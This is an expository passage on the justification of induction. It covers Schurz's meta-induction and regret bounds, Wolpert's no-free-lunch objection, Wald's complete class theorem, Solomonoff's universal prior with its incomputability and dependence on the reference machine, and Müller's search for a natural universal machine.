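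This choice of η requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. A learner that doesn't know this number can instead lower η over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that the excess is then at most √(n ln N), about 48 units in the same example. Schurz states a looser bound of about 85. Under all three bounds, the excess loss per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

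Sterkenburg shows that exponential weighting under log loss, with η = 1, is Bayes' rule, and the starting weights are a prior over the methods in the pool. The earlier limit of log(1/w) on a mixture's excess loss then applies, and for ten equally weighted methods this limit is about 3.3 bits. The general rule can also start from unequal weights, and the version in *MetaCURL* (2024) takes a prior over the methods as an input. So meta-induction still contains a prior, but its guarantee does not require any method in the pool to describe the world correctly.

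### From meta-induction back to induction

The bound does not favour any particular method, so Schurz adds the empirical premise that ordinary scientific induction has so far predicted better than divination, clairvoyance and other rivals. Meta-induction therefore gives it most of the weight. He argues that this avoids Hume's circle because the justification of meta-induction is purely mathematical.

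The weak point is Goodman's riddle. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) observes that many methods have agreed with induction on every past event and will disagree with it later. Suppose the pool contains one method that always predicts green emeralds and another that predicts green for the first 1,000 and blue after that. If the first 1,000 emeralds are green, both methods have perfect records and equal weights, so the learner gives green a probability of 1/2 for the next one. The regret bound still holds. If emeralds stay green, the learner loses only about five more units, at the learning rate above, before the second method's weight becomes negligible. But the past record gave the learner no reason to expect the next emerald to be green rather than blue.

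Schurz replies that nobody has ever used such methods, and that people can track only finitely many. Schurz's 2019 book also excludes them from the pool because they have higher Kolmogorov complexity. Bakshi objects to this exclusion. Preferring simple methods is an assumption about the world of the sort that meta-induction was supposed to do without.

Schurz also proves that a learner can do nearly as well as every method that switches between the basic ones, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This guarantee covers the learner's long-run average, but the learner can't use it to decide which basic method to trust in the next round. Adding all the switching methods to the pool would not help. Schurz points out that if they may switch any number of times, half of them are right about the next event and half are wrong, as in the earlier count of possible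 worlds.

Sterkenburg raises two further objections. First, the argument supports following induction now, while its record is best, but not committing to keep following it. Second, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (Sterkenburg, 2019) argues that the guarantee has to cover a growing pool of methods, because people invent new ones. Schurz's theorem for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds answers at least part of this second objection.

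### Wolpert's reply

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) accepts the regret bounds but denies that they solve Hume's problem. A meta-inductive learner, like every other learner, is wrong half the time on average over all possible sequences of bits.

The two results are consistent. Suppose the events are fair coin flips and the ten methods make unrelated guesses for 1,000 rounds. Each method's expected loss is 500 units, and so is the learner's. By luck, the best of the ten will typically lose only about 476. The learner's regret is therefore about 24 units, well within the bound of 34, even though no method can predict the flips better than chance. Wolpert explains that regret bounds compare methods head to head in the same world, while the no-free-lunch theorems compare their separate averages over all worlds. In standard Bayesian decision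 theory, only expected loss matters, so in his view a head-to-head advantage gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

Wolpert supports this with an example in which cross-validation and anti-cross-validation choose between two candidates, one that predicts the more common label in the training data and one that predicts the less common label. The two procedures always pick opposite candidates, so their error rates on new inputs add up to one. If every input has the same label, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorem, some other prior over worlds must then give anti-cross-validation an expected error below 1/2, and under that prior cross-validation does worse than a coin toss. He concludes that no such method can be guaranteed to succeed whenever any method does.

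Schurz answers that the example excludes the successful rival, anti-cross-validation, from the methods whose predictions the learner can see. If the learner could see its predictions, it would shift its weight to them and approach the same success rate. He adds that the uniform distribution over infinite sequences gives probability zero to the set of all worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run, although there are uncountably many such worlds. For short runs, he relies on the learner both doing well in regular worlds and avoiding large losses in irregular ones.

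Wolpert's reply doesn't refute Schurz's guarantee, because the guarantee holds in every world and doesn't depend on an average over worlds. Wolpert is right that the guarantee gives no reason to expect a low loss. He adds that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so we can learn little from the bounds about how science works. Anyone who adopts exponential weights because of the bound has chosen to limit the largest possible regret instead of the expected loss, and can do so without assigning probabilities to worlds.

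### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald studied such choices in general in the 1940s. In his framework, the world is in one of several states, and a decision procedure chooses an action, possibly at random, after seeing some data. Its risk in a state is its expected loss when that is the true state. One procedure dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. A Bayes procedure minimizes average risk under some prior over the states.

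These definitions give a good reason to avoid dominated procedures, and they don't involve a prior. But Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state the classical result that, with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible procedure is Bayes. Conversely, every Bayes procedure whose prior gives positive weight to all states is admissible.

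We can draw the reason when there are only two states. Each procedure is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states. Choosing between procedures at random gives all the points on the lines between them, so the points form a convex region. An admissible procedure lies on the region's lower-left edge, since a point below it or to its left would dominate it. Because the region is convex, we can draw a straight line through the procedure's point with the whole region on or above the line. The line's slope gives the ratio of two weights. These weights form the prior, and the procedure minimises average risk under it.

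Wald's complete class theorem shows that, under further conditions, every procedure outside the Bayes class is dominated by one inside it. The conditions are needed because sometimes no procedure is admissible. In an example from Duanmu and Roy, the loss can be any number above 0 but not 0 itself, so for every choice there is a better one. This cannot happen if the set of attainable risks includes its limits, as it does with finitely many states, actions and possible observations.

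### Two rules and their hidden priors

The two best-known decision rules that don't use probabilities are maximin and minimax regret. Maximin chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff. Minimax regret calculates how far each action's payoff falls short of the best available payoff in each state, then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Action | Payoff if wet | Payoff if dry | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
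|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Millet | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rice with probability 2/3, otherwise millet | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A farmer who follows maximin picks millet. One who follows minimax regret picks the random choice in the last row if randomizing is allowed, and rice if it isn't.

A Bayesian farmer gives a wet year the probability p. Rice then has an expected payoff of 10p and millet 3 + p, so rice is better if p is above 1/3 and millet is better if p is below 1/3. The maximin farmer therefore behaves like a Bayesian whose p is at most 1/3. The farmer who randomises to minimise regret behaves like one whose p is exactly 1/3, since only that Bayesian is indifferent between the crops and so willing to randomise.

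### Where the equivalence fails

Wald's theorem matches a prior to one decision problem at a time, and the matching prior can change with the payoffs. If rice paid 1,000 in a wet year, the maximin choice would still be millet, but a Bayesian would agree only if the probability of a wet year were at most about 0.3%. If rice paid 16, the minimax-regret choice would be to plant it with probability 4/5, and the matching probability of a wet year would fall from 1/3 to 1/5. A Bayesian who put that probability at 1/3 would plant rice without changing the belief, because the price of rice is no evidence about the weather here.

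Regret can also depend on options that the farmer rejects. Suppose sorghum becomes available and pays 0 in a wet year and 12 in a dry one. If the farmer must pick one crop, the largest regrets are now 12 for rice, 9 for millet and 10 for sorghum. Millet's is the smallest, so the farmer switches from rice to millet. A Bayesian with a fixed prior would never switch from rice to millet because sorghum became available.

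In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms that exclude such behaviour. They concern preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every state. The agent must rank all acts consistently, and its preference between two acts may depend only on the states in which their consequences differ. Its ranking of consequences must not depend on the state, and its choice of which of two events to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. With some technical conditions, these axioms imply that the agent maximises expected utility under the same probability distribution in all its decisions.

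Savage's axioms require much more than avoiding dominated acts, and defenders of maximin or minimax regret can reject some of them. Even an agent that accepts them all is free to choose its prior. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes this as the established Bayesian view, in which rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating but does not constrain the choice of prior.

Admissible and Bayes procedures also don't always match when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a statistician sees one measurement x of an unknown quantity, with normally distributed error, and estimates that the quantity equals x. Under squared error this estimate is admissible, but no ordinary prior makes it Bayes. It would need a prior spread evenly over the whole number line, and the total probability would then be infinite. The estimate is a limit of Bayes procedures, but such limits are not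 always admissible. Charles Stein showed that when a statistician estimates three or more such quantities together, another procedure has a lower total risk than using each measurement as the estimate, whatever the true values are.

Duanmu and Roy note that conditions such as a compact set of states and continuous risks can restore the match. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores it without such conditions by extending the number system. Its priors may give a state an infinitesimal weight, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Roughly, a procedure is admissible exactly when some prior of this kind gives every state some weight and the procedure is optimal under that prior among ordinary procedures.

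The most serious limit for a learner is that, even on finite sequences, a maximin forecaster learns nothing if the possible sequences are unrestricted. The uniform agent always forecasts 1/2. Under squared error this forecast is admissible, because the agent gives every sequence of n bits a positive probability. It is also the maximin forecast, because it loses exactly 1/4 per round on every sequence, while every other forecaster loses more than that on at least one. The maximin forecaster therefore still forecasts 1/2 after a thousand 1s in a row.

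Minimising regret can lead to learning only if the pool of competitors is restricted. If the pool contains just "always 0" and "always 1", a learner with low regret has to start predicting 1 during a long run of 1s. If the pool contains a method for every possible sequence, one of them always predicts perfectly, so regret equals loss and the best worst-case forecast is 1/2 for ever. The pool therefore carries an inductive bias, as a hypothesis class does for a Bayesian.

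## What does the universal prior assume?

A Bayesian learner can learn only what its hypothesis class contains, so one natural aim is to include every hypothesis. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Solomonoff induction predicts by updating this prior with Bayes' rule. It makes only finitely many errors on any sequence with a computable pattern, but no computer can carry it out. Researchers disagree about how much this achieves and whether it justifies a preference for simple hypotheses.

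### Random programs

Suppose we flip a coin repeatedly and feed the results to a computer as its program. The universal prior's probability for a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. The computer is a universal Turing machine of a special kind, called monotone, which reads its input in one direction and cannot erase what it has printed. As a formula,

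M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program p is minimal if removing its last bit would mean its output no longer begins with x. The term 2^(−length of p) is the probability that a sequence of fair coin flips begins with p.

A toy machine with three commands shows how this works, although it is far from universal:

| Input begins with | Probability | What the machine does |
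|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | copies the rest of its input to the output |
| 10 | 1/4 | prints 1s for ever |
| 11 | 1/4 | prints a single 1, then runs for ever without printing |

The machine can print ten 1s by copying them, which requires a 0 and ten 1s as input and has probability 1/2,048, or by the command 10, which has probability 1/4. The total probability of ten 1s is therefore about 0.2505, and that of eleven 1s is about 0.2502. Dividing the second by the first gives a probability of 0.999 that the next symbol after ten 1s is another 1. A patternless string of ten symbols has a probability of only 1/2,048, because the machine can print it only by copying.

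We get the same numbers from a mixture of three hypotheses: fair coin flips with weight 1/2, "always 1" with weight 1/4, and "a single 1, then nothing" with weight 1/4. A universal machine does this for all machines at once. It reads a description of some machine and runs that machine on the rest of the input. If random input spells out the description of machine i with probability wᵢ, then

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

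where νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i, given random input, prints something beginning with x.

We can also start from the mixture and choose the weights directly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the weights 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of i, the hypothesis's position in a fixed list. In this version of Kolmogorov complexity, no program is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin flips can therefore spell out at most one of the programs, so the weights add up to at most one. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg states the stronger result that if we let the machine and the computable weights vary, both constructions produce exactly the same set of functions.

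### Why the probabilities do not add up to one

In the toy machine, M(1) is 3/4, but M(11) is 3/8 and M(10) is 1/8, which add up to only 1/2. The missing 1/4 comes from the command that prints a single 1 and then nothing. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows such gaps.

Programs that stop printing cannot be filtered out, because identifying them is a form of Turing's halting problem, which no general procedure can solve. Leonid Levin therefore enlarged the hypothesis class around 1970. His class contains every semimeasure that some program can approximate from below, by producing rising estimates that approach the true value with no indication of how close they are. A program can list all of these semimeasures, and their mixture is also one of them.

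A Bayesian has reason to object to the missing probability, because someone whose beliefs violate the probability axioms will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). One remedy is to treat the missing probability as the probability that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg finds this odd, since we could have encoded the end of the sequence in the data like anything else.

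The other remedy is to rescale, which can be done in more than one way. Solomonoff's method rescales at every step so that the probabilities of the two continuations sum to 1. In the toy machine, this gives a first symbol of 1 a probability of 3/4. An alternative from Péter Gács, which Leike discusses, drops the programs that stop printing and rescales once, giving a probability of 2/3.

### At most 100 wrong guesses

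The first section stated a limit on how much worse a mixture can predict than one of its hypotheses. The proof takes three steps. Under log loss, a predictor's total loss on x is −log of the probability it gives to the whole of x, because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x).

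This property is known as dominance. Taking −log of both sides gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log νᵢ(x) − log wᵢ,

so the regret against hypothesis i is at most −log wᵢ. The proof makes no assumption about where x came from.

Suppose a hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With logarithms to base 2, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than this hypothesis, however long the sequence runs. If the hypothesis correctly predicts every symbol with certainty, its own loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. Suppose also that the learner always guesses the symbol to which the mixture assigns the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2 and so lost at least one bit. The learner therefore makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

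The mixture can take longer to become confident. Each prediction that gives the true symbol a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.0145 bits of log loss, so under the bound the mixture can give the true symbol a probability of 0.99 or less nearly 6,900 times.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, for random processes, the squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities have a finite expected sum. If the true hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected sum is at most about 69. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

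The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a sequence that repeats one complicated image. The image's shortest program has about a million bits, so the bound is very large, but almost all of the errors happen during the first copy. Other sequences follow one pattern for a long time and then change, so errors can also come late.

The universal prior also makes such changes more probable at some points than at others. After n 1s in a row, it assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to a 0. A break after 1,000,000 symbols is therefore more probable than one after 982,093, because a shorter program can specify 1,000,000. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that an observer who has lost count would average over the possible values of n, which would smooth out these differences.

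### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's 1963 argument, which an earlier section described for methods that guess bits, also works for methods that give probabilities. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence as follows:

1. Let the first bit be 0.
2. Calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the next bit.
3. If this is below 1/2, make the next bit 1. Otherwise make it 0.
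4. Return to step 2.

For both the Laplace agent and the uniform agent, the procedure produces a sequence that is easy to continue. The Laplace agent's sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After the first bit, the agent gives the bits that actually occur probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, never more than 1/2. The uniform agent's sequence is all 0s.

As before, the sequence is computable. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol after the first, so it never learns the sequence. We could repair the predictor by mixing in a hypothesis that predicts this sequence, but the repaired predictor is also computable, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*).

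Solomonoff induction avoids the argument only because it is not computable. If it were, its diagonal sequence would be computable too, and some hypothesis with a positive weight w would predict that sequence perfectly. The dominance bound would then limit the mixture's total loss on the sequence to log(1/w). But the construction makes the mixture lose at least one bit on nearly every symbol, so its total loss would grow without limit, which contradicts the bound.

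Solomonoff and Levin accepted a prior that is not fully computable. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel for longer and longer, adding each program's contribution once it has printed x. But a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimated ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both numbers rise.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that nobody can approximate these predictions from below either. Suppose we could. We write 1s until the rising estimate of the probability that the next symbol is 1 passes 1/2, then write a 0 and start again. The estimate must eventually pass 1/2, because the mixture learns every sequence that ends in 1s forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the mixture should learn it too, but it would give each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2.

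A program can at best produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, with no sign of when they have. Someone who has to predict by a deadline must stop the program before knowing whether its estimates have settled. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

### Is computability the only assumption?

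*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) presents the universal prior as the solution to the old problem of choosing prior probabilities, and says it assumes only that the true distribution is computable. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) calls this assumption "apparently harmless". Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every physical system we know of is computable.

The assumption is broader than it may sound because it concerns the distribution, not the data. A sequence of fair coin flips is almost certainly not computable, but the rule "each symbol has probability 1/2" is. Even a coin with an incomputable bias causes little trouble because, as Leike notes, the mixture contains coins with every rational bias, including some arbitrarily close to the true one.

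Sterkenburg separates two ways of understanding the assumption. One is that it makes a claim about the world, that a computable process generates everything we will ever try to predict. He finds this hard to assess, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature need not share the limits of statisticians. He adds that if we accept the claim, a simple mixture over computable probability distributions would work just as well. Its predicted probabilities would always add up to one, and we would not need semimeasures.

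Alternatively, the computability assumption may restrict only the predictors that Solomonoff induction is compared with. The dominance bound holds on all data, so Solomonoff induction does nearly as well as any computable predictor even if the world is not computable. This resembles Schurz's defence of meta-induction. But people can use Schurz's method, whereas Solomonoff induction is not computable and so falls outside the class of methods it is compared with.

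### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The universal prior combines this with a principle that supporters credit to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, which is to keep every hypothesis that fits. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) explains that every program consistent with the data contributes to the prediction, but the short ones contribute most.

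Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this preference for short programs follows from having no preference among inputs. Suppose the world runs on a program of at most 20 bits, and we consider all 20-bit inputs equally likely. A 10-bit program leaves 10 bits unused, so 1,024 inputs run it. Only 32 inputs run a given 15-bit program, so the shorter program is 32 times as probable. They call this a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

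*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) replies that the argument cannot justify the razor, and that the theory's real assumption is computability. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter locates the problem in the proof of the error bound. The mixture succeeds because it dominates every hypothesis in its class, and dominance requires only that each weight be positive. A hypothesis might have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ because its program is 100 bits long, but the proof never uses that fact. If we gave the same hypothesis a weight of 1/2 for no reason, the bound would fall from 100 wrong guesses to one.

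A prior that gives positive weight to every hypothesis in an infinite class must favor some over others, because the weights have a finite sum and so must shrink towards zero along any list of the hypotheses. But we can list the hypotheses in any order, not only by program length.

The derivation from indifference also depends on what we choose to treat alike. If we treat all output sequences alike instead of all inputs to a universal machine, we get the uniform agent, which never learns. Sterkenburg points out that we don't need coin flips. We get the same set of universal priors if we feed the machines from any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

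The theory shows that a learner who gives more weight to simple hypotheses will learn them faster, but not that they are more likely to be true. A learner who favoured other hypotheses would likewise learn those faster. Rathmanner and Hutter may still be right that our world is full of simple patterns, but their evidence for this, such as the success of image compression, is itself inductive.

### A free lunch for simple problems

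The no-free-lunch theorems average over all problems with equal weight, so a different weighting might favour some algorithms. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) test this in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. An algorithm sees the labels, 0 or 1, of some inputs from a finite set and must label the rest. Lattimore and Hutter draw the labelling from the universal prior, using Solomonoff's rescaling, instead of weighting all labellings equally. They prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below 1/2 on the unseen inputs.

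In their theorem, the inputs are all strings of n bits, and the algorithm sees the labels of all but k of them. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it gives every unseen input the same label, choosing whichever of the two labels has an expected error of at most 1/2.

The advantage comes from the one labelling that consists only of 1s. One short program can print any number of 1s, so the probability of this labelling stays above some positive number however large n becomes. Another 2ᵏ − 1 labellings also have only 1s in the training data. A program for any of them has to specify where the 0s are, and their combined probability approaches zero as n grows. For large enough n, the algorithm therefore gains more from the all-1s labelling than it loses on the others.

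Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". With k = 10 and inputs of 20 bits, the algorithm sees 1,048,566 labels before it predicts the last ten, and the theorem does not establish whether 20 bits are enough. The average also uses the universal prior as the true distribution of problems, so the result gives someone who doubts that problems are distributed this way no reason to adopt that prior. Lattimore and Hutter also cite earlier work showing that some non-uniform distributions provide no free lunch, because all algorithms still perform equally well under them.

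Their other main theorem is more useful because it applies to each labelling separately. The algorithm now picks the simplest labelling that fits the training data. Suppose there are N inputs, a biased coin decides which fraction θ of them the algorithm sees, and the true labelling has a complexity of C bits once the inputs are known. For small θ, large N and a simple set of inputs, the error on the unseen inputs is at most about

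2C / (θN).

With a million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, and a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 2%. For a patternless labelling, C is about as large as N, and the bound exceeds one, so it guarantees nothing. Almost all labellings are patternless, so the theorem does not conflict with the uniform average.

The random choice of training inputs matters. In one of their examples, the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings, and the correct label is the first bit. If the algorithm sees only the eight inputs that begin with 0, the simplest labelling that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random selection would very probably reveal the rule. Like Solomonoff induction, this algorithm is incomputable.

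### A gold standard that no computer can meet

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for induction even though nobody can compute it. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this idea by comparing it to chess. Searching every possible continuation to the end of the game would give perfect play but take far too long. Programs that search a small part of the tree still play extremely well, and the full search gives programmers an ideal to approximate. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) suggests that sequence prediction might count as solved if Solomonoff's model were computable.

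Unlike a chess program, which would play perfectly given enough finite time, a computable approximation to Solomonoff induction has a diagonal sequence however much time we give it. It therefore always lacks the universal reliability that was supposed to make the ideal worth approximating. Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate the ideal excludes no computable method, because for any such method we can design a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation.

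Neth argues that defenders of the universal prior cannot combine two of their replies to critics. When critics object that the prior depends on the reference machine, defenders reply that the priors of different machines almost surely converge to the same predictions. When critics object that the prior is incomputable, defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. Universal priors converge because none of them gives zero probability to anything to which another gives positive probability. Computable approximations are not guaranteed to converge, because each gives zero probability to its own diagonal sequence, to which another approximation may give positive probability.

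Two agents with different priors can disagree more as they see more of the same data. For example, one agent might have a uniform prior over bit sequences, while another puts half of its prior on "always 0" and half on the uniform prior. If every bit is 0, the first agent always gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, but the second agent's probability approaches 1.

We could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but they would then all exclude some computable pattern in advance. Neth also considers the reply that an agent might hold the incomputable prior itself and use approximations only to report its beliefs, but he doubts that a physical agent can hold such a prior.

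The dilemma removes a guarantee, but it does not show that sensible approximations will disagree in practice. If two computable mixtures both give the true hypothesis a positive weight, their predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other.

Belot's results concern how much a computable predictor has to exclude. Every such predictor learns infinitely many computable sequences and fails on infinitely many. The two infinities are the same size, so Belot compares the sets with a game instead of by counting. Two players take turns for ever, each adding one or more bits to a string. The first player wins if the predictor learns the resulting sequence, which here means that its rate of wrong guesses falls to zero. Otherwise, the second player wins.

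The second player can always win by at least doubling the length of the string at each turn, adding only bits that the predictor guesses wrong. After each of these turns, at least half of the guesses so far have been wrong, so the error rate cannot fall to zero. If the predictor is computable, so is this strategy. Mathematicians call a set "effectively meagre" when the second player has a computable winning strategy, and regard such a set as very small.

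Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this result requires no probability distribution over worlds. But a set can be small in this sense and still contain every sequence people ever encounter, because natural processes need not follow the second player's strategy. The same strategy defeats Solomonoff induction, but the second player must then calculate incomputable predictions, and the resulting sequence is also incomputable.

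## How much does the choice of programming language matter?

Solomonoff induction usually gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program can differ between two machines, but the limit is too loose to help much on short data. Attempts to single out one natural machine have failed. A recent proposal instead gives the machine all the information the learner already has.

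### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U can simulate V, there is a string of bits, called a translator, that makes U treat whatever input follows exactly as V would. Putting the translator in front of any program for V turns it into a program for U. If K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that print x on the two machines, and c is the length of the translator, then

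K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator for every x.

According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff published the basic ideas of this theory in a November 1960 report, and Marvin Minsky drew attention to the theorem in April 1961. Kolmogorov began lecturing on the subject in Moscow at about the same time.

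The theorem carries over to the universal prior. Random input to U begins with the translator with probability 2^(−c), so

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

Therefore, as in the dominance bound, the predictor based on U loses at most c bits more than the predictor based on V, whatever the data.

### A translator of 1,000 bits

If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the length of only 125 characters of text, one machine can give a hypothesis 2^1000 times as much weight as the other does, a factor with 302 digits. The prior odds between two hypotheses can change by the same factor, or by more if one hypothesis gains weight while the other loses it. Suppose the first hypothesis correctly predicts every symbol with certainty, and the second gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. Each symbol then doubles the odds in favour of the first, so a learner needs 1,000 symbols to cancel a factor of 2^1000.

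The limit on errors changes in the same way. If the limit for a pattern is 100 wrong guesses on one machine, it may be 1,100 on the other. A learner with only 1,000 symbols to predict could then get every one wrong without exceeding the limit. Leike and Hutter note that the error bound guarantees nothing on a sequence shorter than the shortest program for the pattern.

A difference of 1,000 bits in complexity hardly matters for a sequence of a billion symbols. Sterkenburg points out that this depends on choosing the two machines before the sequence. The difference per symbol then shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

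Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, since the predictions of universal predictors based on different machines converge as the data grow. But this convergence holds only almost surely. Sterkenburg cites a proof that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Another response is to count as predictions of the theory only those that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as general practice in the field. On every machine, for example, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s grows. But the theory then makes no prediction about the next symbol after exactly 1,000 1s, and a learner needs predictions of that kind.

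### Machines made to order

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much a string's probability can depend on the choice of universal machine. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine will almost certainly have no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print s if its input is 0, and run the ordinary machine on the rest of the input if the first bit is 1. This machine is also universal, because it can do everything the ordinary one can with one extra bit of input, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

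The same trick brings back Goodman's riddle. Let 1 stand for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one. If the first bit of its input is 0, the "grue machine" prints 1,000 greens and then blues for ever. If the first bit is 1, it runs an ordinary machine on the rest. Suppose the ordinary machine gives 1,000 greens in a row a probability of 1/1,000, and gives 1,001 greens almost the same. The two machines then compare as follows:

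| | Ordinary machine | Grue machine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1,000 greens | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Probability of 1,001 greens | about 0.001 | about 0.0005 |
| Probability of green after 1,000 greens | close to 1 | about 0.001 |
| Total log loss after 1,000 greens | about 10 bits | about 1 bit |
| Total log loss after 1,001 greens | about 10 bits | about 11 bits |

After 1,000 green emeralds, the grue machine assigns a probability close to 1 to the next being blue. If it is green, the extra program is ruled out and the two machines make identical predictions afterwards. The grue machine's total loss is then one bit more than the ordinary machine's, which is exactly what the invariance theorem allows for a one-bit translator. The theorem limits the total loss, but a machine can still assign a high probability to a wrong prediction at the one moment that matters to us.

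A designer can also build a whole pattern of probabilities into a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing any universal prior with another distribution that a program can approximate from below yields a universal prior, however small the original's share. For example, we can mix the uniform distribution, which gives every next bit a probability of 1/2, with a universal prior that has a weight of 2^(−40). For the first 20 bits, the mixture's predictions differ from 1/2 by less than one in a million, even if every bit is a 1. If the original prior gave "always 1" a weight of 2^(−10), that hypothesis matches the uniform distribution's weight only after about fifty 1s.

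A preference for short programs does not by itself rule out any pattern of predictions over a fixed stretch of data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that every prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because we can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller's second machine looks contrived, and Müller tried to express this mathematically. A single bit makes it behave like the ordinary machine, but making the ordinary machine imitate it takes a specific string of about a million bits. Perhaps unnatural machines in general are the ones that are hard to imitate.

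Müller studied a random walk among universal machines. Once a universal machine has read one bit, it waits for the rest of the input and may behave like a different universal machine. The walk moves from machine to machine as random bits arrive, skipping any bit that would destroy universality. If the walk had a stationary distribution, in which each machine's probability stays the same after further steps, those probabilities would measure how natural each machine is. Averaging the machines' universal priors with these weights would then give a prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

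No stationary distribution exists. Müller proves this with an endless series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which he compares to a computer virus. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If all of them are 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The chance of never leaving is

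(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning, whereas a stationary distribution would require it to return with certainty.

Müller also gives a more general argument. Suppose we rename all possible outputs, so that every machine prints the new name in place of the old one. This does not change which machines can imitate which. Any probabilities that depend only on imitation must therefore be the same for a string and its new name. But we can rename a string to any of infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings cannot all have the same positive probability.

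Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set restarts as one fixed machine whenever a certain word appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the word and the fixed machine, and renaming the outputs of the whole set gives an equally good set.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. We can describe the state of a gas as a string of bits by listing the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the complexity of the string may change with the order. The renaming argument is convincing against any method that treats all encodings alike. A method that prefers one encoding could avoid this objection, but its author would have to justify the preference.

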